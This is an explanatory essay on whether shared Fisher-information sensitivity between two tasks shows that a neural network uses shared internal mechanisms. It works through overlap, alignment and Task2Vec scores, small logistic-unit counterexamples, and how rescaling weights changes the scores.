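# Whether shared Fisher sensitivity between tasks implies shared internal mechanisms

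## Fisher information and the scores that compare two tasks

The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics, where Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1922. For a neural network, it measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the weights, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. Machine-learning researchers use it to speed up training, to protect old skills while a network learns new ones, and to decide which layers to edit. They also use it to compare two tasks, by computing the matrix for each task and scoring how similar the two matrices are. When the score is high, researchers often conclude that the network uses the same representations, or the same internal machinery, for both tasks. This conclusion dates back to at least 2016, when *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues) drew it from an experiment on handwritten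 digits. Whether it follows depends on what the matrix measures and how the score is calculated from the two matrices.

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function φ. In the notation of Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, layer i computes

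aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

with the input x as a₀. The entries of aᵢ are the layer's activations, and they change with every input. The weights (the offsets count among them here) stay put from one input to the next, and only training moves them.

The last layer's output determines a probability distribution p(y|x) over possible answers y, such as the ten possible digits in an image. The loss measures how badly that distribution fits the right answer. It is usually −log p(y|x) for the right answer y, which is near zero when that answer's probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

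### What the Fisher measures

Let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to all n weights, for one input and one answer. The Fisher information matrix, the Fisher for short, is

F = E[g gᵀ]

Here g gᵀ is the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. E averages over inputs x from the task and answers y drawn from the network's own distribution p(y|x), rather than the dataset's labels.

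The link to sensitivity runs through the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two agree. Shift the weights by a small vector δ. The output distribution then moves, as Martens derives, by

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

with an error of third order in δ. No first-order term appears, because probabilities sum to one: a weight change that makes some answers likelier must make others less likely, and averaged over the network's own answers g comes to zero. What remains is the curvature of log p, whose average under that same distribution is exactly −F. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, print the formula without the ½. The slip does no harm to comparisons between tasks, since every score below discards the overall scale.

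For example, a single unit with two weights can assign probability p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) to answer 1 and 1 − p to answer 0, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of the log-probability of answer y is (y − p)x, and the Fisher for a single input is p(1 − p) x xᵀ. When both weights are zero and x = (1, 1), p is ½ and all four entries of the Fisher are ¼. If both weights then increase by 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00498. If instead one increases by 0.1 and the other decreases by 0.1, the formula gives zero, which is exact because the sum inside σ doesn't change.

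### Two shortcuts: dataset labels and the diagonal

Much of the published work computes something cheaper or handier than F. The empirical Fisher uses the dataset's label for each input where the definition calls for a draw from the network's own distribution. The name suggests a sample estimate of F. It is nothing of the kind, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out, because the labels come from the data and not from the model. The two matrices do converge if the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data for its size, but Kunstner and colleagues think both conditions unlikely to hold in practice. (Statisticians add to the muddle. Some of them say "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with dataset inputs and model-drawn answers, which machine-learning papers call simply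 the Fisher.)

In least-squares regression, the Fisher sums ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where f is the network's prediction. The empirical Fisher multiplies each term by the squared error on that example, so it is zero for a network that fits its data perfectly, however sensitive the output is to its weights. Similarly, if the two-weight unit puts probability 0.99 on the correct answer, the factor in front of x xᵀ is 0.0099 in the Fisher and 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher.

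Scores that compare tasks normalise away the overall shrinkage, but not the weighting of examples. The examples on which the network errs most dominate the empirical Fisher, so a score built on it partly compares the network's mistakes on the two tasks. Kunstner and colleagues worry that the empirical Fisher is spreading from optimization into studies of how networks behave, where a poor approximation leads to wrong conclusions, not just slow training. Drawing one answer per input from the network's own distribution fixes the problem, because the resulting average is an unbiased estimate of F and takes the same amount of computation.

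The other shortcut is the diagonal Fisher, which keeps only one number per weight, the average of gᵢ². The full Fisher of a network with n weights has n² entries. The small digit classifier that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used for their comparison has roughly 130,000 weights, so its full Fisher has about 17 billion entries. Researchers often take both shortcuts together. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), a study of which layers of a language model to fine-tune, starts from the general definition and then computes only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The diagonal omits all interactions between weights. In the two-weight example, it predicts a KL divergence of 0.0025 for both changes, but the correct values are 0.005 for the first and zero for the second.

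### Three scores for a pair of tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues begin by dividing each Fisher by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so that the normalised matrices F̂₁ and F̂₂ both have trace one. They then take the squared Fréchet distance between the two, which lies between zero and one, and subtract it from one:

Fisher overlap = 1 − ½ tr(F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½)

The exponent ½ stands for a matrix square root. (Their appendix also writes the squared distance as half the norm of F̂₁^½ − F̂₂^½. That version lacks a square on the norm, and a reader who codes it as printed will get wrong numbers.) For diagonal Fishers the formula collapses to something simple. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the normalised diagonal entries of the two tasks. Each list sums to one, like a probability distribution over the weights, and

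Fisher overlap = Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum is zero when no weight has a positive entry for both tasks. It is one when the two original Fishers are proportional.

Fisher alignment treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

Fisher alignment = ⟨F₁, F₂⟩ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖)

where ⟨F₁, F₂⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖F‖ is the square root of ⟨F, F⟩. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, computes this on the empirical Fisher and shows what the numerator amounts to: it equals E[(gᵀg′)²], with g a gradient from one task and g′ an independent gradient from the other. So alignment is high when typical gradients for the two tasks lie along the same lines in weight space. The square throws away the sign. Two tasks whose training would push the same weights in exactly opposite directions can score a perfect 1, and the same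 goes for Fisher overlap, because F itself is built from products that do not change when g becomes −g.

Achille and colleagues built the Task2Vec distance by representing each task as a list of numbers, designed so that similar tasks have similar lists. Fishers from different networks can't be compared entry by entry, so they use the same "probe network" for every task, a ResNet-34 image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet photo collection. For each new task, they retrain only the final classifier layer and then compute the diagonal Fisher of all the layers below, whose weights are the same for every task. The retraining is essential because the Fisher doesn't use the labels directly. For two tasks on the same images, the Fishers can differ only through the retrained classifier and its predictions.

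Those lower layers consist mostly of filters, small groups of weights that slide across the image, each producing one map of activations. The weights within a filter usually depend on one another, so Achille and colleagues average their Fisher entries to get one score per filter. Because gradients computed at a single setting of the weights may give a noisy estimate, they add random noise to the weights and look for how much each filter can tolerate before the predictions get worse, while pulling the amount of noise towards a common default level. Filters that tolerate little noise have high Fisher scores.

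With Fa and Fb as the resulting lists for tasks a and b, the symmetric distance is

d(a, b) = cosine distance between Fa/(Fa + Fb) and Fb/(Fa + Fb)

with the division done separately for each filter, and the cosine distance equal to one minus the cosine. The division is there because different filters have scores on very different scales. Any factor that inflates one filter's score equally for both tasks cancels, so a filter with tiny scores counts as much as one with huge scores. Achille and colleagues also define an asymmetric variant for choosing which pretrained network to start from, which subtracts a multiple of the first task's distance from a trivial task and so favours starting points that have learned something complex.

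These three scores can differ greatly on the same pair of tasks. Suppose two tasks have diagonal Fishers over the same 201 weights. One weight carries half of each task's total sensitivity. Task a spreads its other half evenly over a hundred weights, and task b spreads its other half evenly over a different hundred. The Fisher overlap is 0.5, matching the half of the sensitivity that the tasks share. The Fisher alignment is 0.99, because squaring makes the one large entry outweigh the two hundred small ones. The Task2Vec distance, with each weight standing in for a filter, is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, because the shared weight has no more influence on the score than any of the two hundred unshared ones. A report that two tasks have "similar Fishers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

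### Where the inference comes from

Comparing tasks was a side question for Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Their subject was catastrophic forgetting: a network that has learned task A and then trains on task B tends to lose A abruptly, because training on B overwrites weights that A needs. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

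Here θᵢᴬ is the value of weight i after the network has learned A, Fᵢ is that weight's entry in the diagonal Fisher for A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly when the output for A is more sensitive to that weight. The formal justification is Bayesian. The data for A imply a probability distribution over weight settings. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian centred on θᴬ, with the diagonal Fisher as its precision, and use that as the prior for B.

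van de Ven (2025) notes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the original paper gives no details of how the Fisher was computed and came with no official code. He compares five variants that others have since used, ranging from an exact average over every possible class to a version that sums the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring, so that gradients of opposite sign cancel. Popular software libraries ship the batched version, which is probably why it is the most common one in this field. On CIFAR-10 split into five two-class tasks, elastic weight consolidation reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact version, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with the batched version, against 69.5% with no penalty. The penalty evidently works fairly well even with a crude Fisher, if one retunes λ. The same may not hold for a comparison score,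 because it has no λ to retune.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned several tasks in a row with the penalty used separate weights for each task or shared weights between them. They used permuted versions of MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each version shuffles the pixels of every image in the same random way and leaves the labels unchanged. The network had six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 100 units each, and it trained for 100 passes through each dataset. In one condition, the shuffle affected only an 8×8 square in the middle of the image, or 64 of the 784 pixels. In the other, it affected a 26×26 square of 676 pixels, nearly the whole image. They plotted the Fisher overlap between the two tasks against depth in the network.

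Before giving the results, "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" explains how to read the overlap score. A small overlap would mean that the tasks depend on different sets of weights. A large one would mean that both tasks use the same weights, or in the paper's words, that "EWC enables sharing of representations". With the small patch, the two tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. With the large patch, the overlap was small in the early layers, but according to the paper, the layers near the output were still reused for both tasks. The paper attributes this to the large shuffle making the inputs very different while leaving the outputs, the ten digit labels, the same.

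A representation is a pattern of activations, and this experiment compared no activations. It also didn't test whether switching off part of a late layer would impair both tasks. The tasks may well share processing in the late layers, since the early layers receive two different scramblings of the image while the late layers classify the same ten digits, but one could guess that before measuring anything. The small-patch condition confirms that nearly identical tasks get a high score, as they would on any reasonable measure of similarity. It doesn't rule out a high score for two tasks that use the same weights in different ways. The inference from weights to representations therefore rests on interpretation alone.

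Later papers take the same step, or a similar one, in settings increasingly far from the original. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) applies the overlap formula, with a diagonal empirical Fisher, to pairs of separate networks to explain why averaging the weights of several models works. The models may use the same weights for knowledge they share and different weights for knowledge they don't. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) group the components of a language model's weight matrices by strength and compute each group's overlap between the pretraining text and a new task. The overlap falls steadily from the strong components to the weak ones, and they take the strong components to be reusable and the weak ones to be task-specific. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) compares only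 the few directions in which each Fisher is largest and treats their overlap as a measure of task similarity.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, are more cautious about what they infer from the score. They want to make a model that handles both images and text forget facts about particular people without damaging its ability to see. For each person, they compare the diagonal Fisher for questions that require stored knowledge ("Where does this person live?") with the one for questions that the picture alone can answer, such as the colour of someone's hair. They call the result Fisher overlap, but it is a cosine, and so a diagonal version of what this report calls Fisher alignment. Among the component families, it is lowest in the feed-forward blocks of the language part. Ko and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the two abilities share more parameters, and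 hence that editing one will interfere more with the other. To find where the model stores and retrieves the facts, they instead restore activations or transplant weights and check whether the right answer returns.

A forecast of interference is a claim about how the outputs will change when the weights change, which is the kind of thing the Fisher measures. A claim about shared representations or reusable components concerns what the network computes with its weights fixed. If the outputs for two tasks are sensitive to the same weights, does that show that the same computation serves both?

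## What a shared mechanism is, and the argument premise by premise

Saying that two tasks share a mechanism can mean several things, which aren't always true together. It can mean that the same weights matter to both tasks, so that changing them changes both outputs. It can mean that those weights do the same job in both, as when the weights that detect vertical strokes do so whether the network is reading digits or letters. It can also mean that the network runs the same algorithm for both tasks, possibly in two different places with no weights in common. Researchers who infer shared representations or reusable components from Fisher scores usually mean that the weights do the same job, and sometimes that the network runs the same algorithm.

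### One part used twice, one algorithm built twice

One household weighs both flour and parcels on a single scale. Its neighbours own two scales of the same model, one for flour and one for parcels. Both households weigh things by the same method, but only the first uses the same part for both tasks. If the scale used for flour breaks, only the neighbours can still weigh a parcel. Recalibrating the first household's scale corrects both uses, but the neighbours have to recalibrate each scale separately.

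Networks seem to contain such pairs. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) studied questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The compact way to answer is to store everyone's relationships once, in a lookup function f, and apply it twice, as f(f(Bob, mother), boss). But a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes its input through its layers in one direction. Once the early layers have looked up Bob's mother, the computation can't return to them to look up her boss. Unless the model outputs the intermediate answer and takes it back as input, it seems to need a second copy of the facts in later layers, so that it computes f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss).

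Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, on questions about fictional people, and estimated how much information each model had stored. If a transformer can hold about two bits per weight, as earlier work had found, the results fitted two copies of each fact, one for each step, far better than one copy or separate memorisation of every two-step answer. If models store two copies, a fact practised only as a first step can't be used as a second step, and performance on held-out questions fitted this prediction too. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer, the results suggested that they stored each fact once. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence isn't conclusive, and they couldn't find the intermediate answers in the models' activations.

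Two other papers suggest the same thing, though. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that interventions on the first entity in a chain had their strongest effect in the first layer, and interventions on the second mainly in the second and third layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) forced the lower and upper four layers of a model to use the same weights. Reasoning learned in the lower layers then carried over to the upper ones, so what the model learned for one use was available for the other.

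### Why the level of description matters

Whether two computations count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. At the coarsest level, all tasks share the step "turn the input into an answer". If the description includes every activation to the last decimal, almost no two tasks share anything.

One real example is modular addition, in which small networks learn to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. They do this by placing each number at a point on a circle. Earlier work described two distinct circuits for the task, where a circuit is a small subgraph of a network's components thought to produce the behaviour. The "Clock" adds the two angles, and the "Pizza" adds the two points as arrows from the centre. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate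 version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result from number theory, despite their low-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the units that respond to the same frequency around the circle and analysed each group as a whole. Clock and Pizza networks then showed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They also argue that the angle-adding Clock doesn't arise in ordinary training at all, so part of the old contrast was a mistake, and the rest depended on the level at which the networks were described.

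Similarity between algorithms can also come in degrees. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each and scored how hard it was to tell two families of variants apart by their activations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Two transformers that sort in opposite orders run the same algorithm if "sort, then compare" is the level of interest. Sun and Toneva show that a notion of sameness with no chosen level of abstraction gives pathological results, so they prefer the word "interpretation" to "algorithm".

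Philosophers of biology reached a similar view of mechanisms in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) identifies four elements in the main definitions: a phenomenon, parts, causal relations between the parts, and their organization. A part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, so the phenomenon sets the mechanism's boundary. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where a mechanism ends, always depends partly on convention. The claim that two tasks share a mechanism is therefore not definite until it specifies what they share, but a specific claim such as "both tasks sort the list" is still true or false of a given network.

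### The argument, and a small unit to test it on

The inference from Fisher overlap to a shared mechanism has four steps:

1. Two tasks have a high Fisher overlap, so both outputs change under the same small weight changes.
2. So both tasks use those weights.
3. So those weights do the same computation for both tasks.
4. So the tasks share a mechanism.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues cover the whole distance in their one-sentence reading of a large overlap.

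One logistic unit is enough to test the argument. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. It gives answer 1 with probability p = σ(z), where the logit z is

z = 4(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − b)

and both weights equal 1. A context signal, which stands in for the instruction that tells a larger network what to do, sets the threshold b. With b = 0.5 the unit computes OR, so answer 1 is likely when at least one input is on. With b = 1.5 it computes AND, and both inputs must be on.

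| Inputs on | OR: p | OR: p(1 − p) | AND: p | AND: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| one | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| both | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.105 |

The Fisher is the average of 16p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the four input combinations. It has the same form as for the earlier two-weight unit, except for the factor of 16, which comes from squaring the 4 in the logit. For OR, the diagonal entries are 0.430 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.010. For AND, the diagonal entries are 0.840 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.420.

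After division by the trace, both diagonals become (½, ½), and the diagonal overlap is exactly 1. The full matrices differ a little. Each splits its total sensitivity between two directions in weight space: changing both weights together, and changing them in opposite ways. For OR the shares are 0.511 and 0.489, and for AND they are 0.75 and 0.25. The overlap is therefore

√(0.511 × 0.75) + √(0.489 × 0.25) ≈ 0.97

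By either version of the score the two tasks look nearly or exactly identical, although they require different answers on half of the inputs.

### From overlap to use

The first step nearly restates what the Fisher measures. If two Fishers are proportional, the formula KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ makes the effects of every small weight change proportional too. At an overlap of 0.97, the effects are only roughly proportional. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the AND output nearly three times as much as the OR output, with KL divergences of 0.0126 and 0.0044, because the OR output is already close to 1 when both inputs are on. Raising one weight and lowering the other gives a KL divergence of 0.0042 for both outputs. Still, reading 0.97 as "the same weights matter" is not far wrong here.

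The loss of the gradient's sign matters more. Suppose b stays at 0.5 and the context flips the sign of the logit instead. The unit now computes OR in one context and NOR (answer 1 only if neither input is on) in the other. Increasing w₁ makes answer 1 more likely under OR and less likely under NOR. But the two Fishers are identical, because the flip changes p to 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) unchanged, and changes the gradient of the logit from 4x to −4x, which leaves the gradient's product with itself unchanged. The overlap is therefore exactly 1, whether we use the full Fisher or only its diagonal, even though the two tasks disagree on every input.

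For a weight matrix in the final layer, Sweeney splits the squared product behind Fisher alignment into two factors. The gradient on one example is the product of the activation vector a coming in and the error vector e coming back from the output, so that

(gᵀg′)² = (aᵀa′)² (eᵀe′)²

with the primed vectors from the other task. The squared product is large when both tasks send similar activations into the weights and get back errors that are either similar or opposite.

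OR and NOR are a fairly favorable case for the inference. In both contexts the unit computes whether any input is on, and only the label on the answer differs. Training on the two tasks wouldn't cause a conflict, because the right answers flip along with the output, which makes the gradient of the loss the same for both.

OR and NOR really conflict only when the flip is absent. An untrained unit with both weights and the threshold at zero, and no context signal, gives p = ½ for every input. For each input x, the OR and NOR labels then push the weights in opposite directions, one by 2x and the other by −2x. The Fishers are again identical because they don't depend on the labels. So two tasks can have an overlap of 1 whether they can share these weights perfectly or can't both be learned in them.

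The step from sensitivity to use is defensible on the interventionist account of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as popular among writers on mechanisms. On this account, one variable is causally relevant to another if some ideal intervention on the first changes the second. Small changes to a weight are interventions, and the Fisher information measures how much they change the output. In this sense, a model performing a task uses every weight to which its output is sensitive.

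The everyday sense of "use" is stricter because it requires a weight to contribute to the output. The OR unit could have a third input x₃, on at random half the time, with a weight w₃ of zero. Deleting that connection wouldn't change the output, yet the Fisher entry for w₃ is 0.63, higher than the 0.43 for each of the weights on the two inputs that determine the output. A Fisher entry includes the activation entering the weight and the effect of changing the weight, but not the weight's current contribution.

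A defender can reply that w₃ matters because its value of zero keeps an irrelevant input out. I think that is right, but in this weak sense of "use", two tasks can overlap heavily because both need the same weights to stay at zero.

### From use to function

The argument depends on the step from use to a shared job. If a weight's job is just the arithmetic it performs, the step is always true. The weight w₁ multiplies x₁ by 1 in both contexts, so it does the same computation for OR and AND. But this holds for every fixed weight in every network, whatever the overlap, so a high score isn't needed to establish it. The step is informative only if the job is described at a higher level, such as "detect whether any input is on", and there the OR/AND unit is a counterexample. What its two weights accomplish depends on the threshold, which the comparison left out. If each context's threshold is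 counted as a separate weight, the diagonal overlap falls from 1 to 0.48, although the unit works exactly as before.

A better defence comes from research that looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) observes that a network doesn't seem to use all its weights on every input, and reasons that if many inputs repeatedly use the same group of weights, the group may belong to one mechanism. By the same logic, two tasks that repeatedly use the same group would share that mechanism.

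But Bushnaq and colleagues treat joint use as a starting point. They note that a network's weights form one long vector with no obvious division into parts, so their method has to learn one. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and trains these pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. Deleting any combination of the others must leave the output nearly unchanged, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied this method to a small language model with 67 million weights, and studied which inputs each piece responds to and how the pieces interact before assigning any functions.

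Fisher overlap involves none of this. It averages over each whole task before comparing the tasks, and the diagonal version also discards information about which weights work together. Suppose task a relies on weights 1 and 2 for half of its inputs and on weights 3 and 4 for the rest, while task b relies on 1 and 3 for half and on 2 and 4 for the rest. If all these sensitivities are equal, the diagonal overlap is 1, even though the tasks share no group of weights that work together.

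Neuroscientists have met the same problem with brain regions. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2012) describes an analysis of 1,127 imaging experiments from ten cognitive domains, such as vision, emotion and reasoning. For each domain, the analysis recorded which regions were active and which pairs of regions tended to be active together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two domains was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for pairs. In random networks of the same size, the overlaps were 0.50 and 0.14. The brain apparently uses many of the same regions for different purposes, but in different combinations.

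This doesn't rule out a shared operation at the local level. Anderson and Penner-Wilger suspect that a single patch of cortex performs the same operation in representing fingers and in representing numbers. The overlap alone didn't show what that operation might be, so they had to search through dozens of other tasks that activate the patch and work out what operation those tasks could all require.

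Evidence so far indicates that a shared component in a language model need not have a fixed role. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found that the same attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) respond to different facts when the task changes, even with the weights unchanged. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also notes that a head reused by several tasks often produces a different output for each.

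### Does a shared sum count as a shared mechanism?

Even if the weights do the same job in both tasks, concluding that the tasks share a mechanism requires a further step. In the OR/AND unit, w₁ and w₂ add up the inputs, so the same inputs give the same sum in both contexts. One can therefore describe the unit as running a single algorithm that counts the inputs that are on and compares the count with an adjustable threshold. This description is useful because it correctly predicts that a threshold of 2.5 would make the unit favour answer 0 on every input, and that cutting the connection from x₁ would harm both tasks.

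On the philosophers' definition, however, OR and AND are two phenomena and so have two mechanisms, with the summation as a common part. Similarly, a car's brakes and engine both act through the wheels, but stopping and accelerating have different mechanisms. It is most accurate to say that the tasks share a summation step and differ in the threshold, and saying so makes it mostly unnecessary to argue over the word "mechanism".

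Even this may be too generous, since every unit in a network adds up weighted inputs, and so any two tasks that pass through the same unit would share a step. The sum is a count here because the two weights are equal and the inputs mean the same thing in both contexts. If the inputs stood for smoke and heat in one context and for a knock and a bark in the other, the arithmetic, the Fishers and the overlap would all stay the same, but the contexts would share only a general-purpose adder. Large models have general-purpose parts of this kind too. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the circuit for every task included all of the model's feed-forward blocks.

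It is also unclear what counts as "the" mechanism for even one task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. They then enumerated the possible explanations and found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

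Training one network on several gates at once, with the same inputs and a separate output for each gate, reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. When each task has so many candidate explanations, it may be easy to find one for OR that resembles one for AND. Méloux and colleagues suggest that multiple explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network. But claiming that two tasks share a mechanism presupposes some way to choose among the candidates.

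### From low overlap to separate mechanisms

Researchers also use low overlap to argue that two tasks have separate mechanisms. They reason that the two outputs react to different weights, so the tasks use different weights and therefore involve different computations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned partly in this way when they took the low overlap in their early layers to mean that the network had allocated separate capacity to each task.

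For low overlap, the first step again follows from the definition, at least for the diagonal Fisher. The next step, to "different weights in use", is riskier than the corresponding step for high overlap because it treats low sensitivity as evidence that a task doesn't need a weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this assumption on a network that had learned the video game Breakout. They added random noise to the weights only in directions where the Fisher predicted no effect on the output. This hurt performance as much as noise that was merely smaller where the Fisher was larger. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Two tasks may therefore depend on the same weights even when those weights have little effect on the overlap score.

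The step from different weights to different computations fails. A counterexample is a network with two copies of the OR unit that have the same weights and threshold, where the context determines which copy's answer reaches the output. For one task, the Fisher has entries of 0.430 for the first copy's two weights and zeros for the second copy's two weights. For the other task, the entries are reversed. The Fisher overlap and Fisher alignment are both 0, and the Task2Vec distance is at its maximum of 1. Yet the two tasks have the same truth table, and the network computes it in the same way for both, using a different copy of the unit for each.

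The duplicated lookups in two-step questions are probably a natural case of this, although Johnston and colleagues didn't compute Fishers. Partial duplication may be more common. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that six instruction-following tasks share a common scheme for forming and carrying out an instruction, but implement it with components that are partly specific to each task. A low Fisher overlap between two such tasks would correctly reflect the differences in the weights they rely on, but would wrongly suggest that they use different algorithms.

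Whether the two OR copies count as separate mechanisms depends on why one is asking. They are separate for someone who wants to edit one task without damaging the other, because deleting either copy leaves the other working. Someone who wants to know how the network solves the problem has only one solution to understand, since an explanation of either copy covers both. But the copies stay alike only until something changes one of them, as when further training corrects an error in the first but not the second.

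## Dependence on how the network is parameterized

Different sets of weights can give a network the same function but different Fisher scores. For example, a hidden unit with the ReLU nonlinearity passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply all its incoming weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large on every input. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) describe this rescaling as one of several that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged.

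The rescaling doesn't alter the mechanism either. The unit activates on the same inputs, and deleting it harms performance by the same amount. Two tasks that shared a mechanism before the rescaling still share it afterwards, so a score that measures shared mechanisms should not change.

### How the Fisher changes with the weights

Suppose we replace the weights θ by new weights θ′, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂θᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ, which gives the change in each old weight when a new one changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the new weights is g′ = Jᵀg. J doesn't depend on the input or the answer, so it comes out of the average:

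F′ = E[g′g′ᵀ] = Jᵀ E[ggᵀ] J = JᵀFJ

Under this rule, the Fisher predicts the same KL divergence in both parameterizations. A small change δ′ in the new weights corresponds to a change δ = Jδ′ in the old ones, so δ′ᵀF′δ′ = δᵀFδ.

Reparameterizing the network generally changes the numbers inside the Fisher matrix. The trace becomes tr(FJJᵀ), which generally differs from tr(F). The eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches its own special directions, would stay fixed if F transformed to J⁻¹FJ. But F transforms to JᵀFJ, and the two rules agree only when Jᵀ = J⁻¹, that is, when J is a rotation or reflection. Even a rotation can change the diagonal, as happens when one rewrites two weights as their scaled sum and difference. Fisher overlap can therefore depend on the parameterization, because it starts by dividing by the trace and researchers usually compute it from the diagonal alone.

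### A rescaled unit

Take a network with two hidden ReLU units whose activations h₁ and h₂ feed a single output, v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. The output is the predicted mean of a number with Gaussian noise of variance one. In that case the Fisher entry for each outgoing weight is simply the average squared activation that enters it. Suppose the two units are never on at the same time, so the off-diagonal entries are zero, and that the diagonals are (0.9, 0.1) for task A and (0.1, 0.9) for task B. Task A relies mostly on the first unit and task B mostly on the second. The Fisher overlap is

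√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing v₁ by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The activation entering v₁ becomes ten times as large, so the Fisher entry for v₁ grows a hundredfold for both tasks. The diagonals become (90, 0.1) and (10, 0.9). Dividing each by its trace gives about (0.999, 0.001) and (0.917, 0.083), and the overlap is 0.97. A factor of 100, which also leaves the function unchanged, would raise the overlap to 0.9996.

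Rescaling can also reverse a ranking of task similarity, even when all comparisons take place within one network. Suppose a task C has diagonal (0.001, 0.999), so it hardly uses the first unit. B's overlap is 0.96 with C and 0.60 with A in the original network, but 0.56 with C and 0.97 with A in the rescaled network. A researcher would draw opposite conclusions from the two networks about which task B resembles more.

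Researchers studying flat minima ran into this problem earlier. Many of them believe that networks generalise better when the loss curves only gently around the trained weights. Petzka and colleagues trained a small image classifier under many settings and found that curvature correlated with the gap between training and test error. They then rescaled the layers of each network by random factors between 5 and 25, with compensating changes elsewhere that kept its predictions the same. The correlation nearly vanished for the plain curvature measures.

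### Comparisons that survive

Rescaling the unit doesn't change the Task2Vec distance, because dividing by the combined entries cancels the factor of 100. The lists are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both before and after rescaling, so their cosine stays at 0.22. But the division also makes an unimportant weight count as much as an important one. The second weight still counts as much as the first, even though it now accounts for only about a thousandth of task A's total sensitivity.

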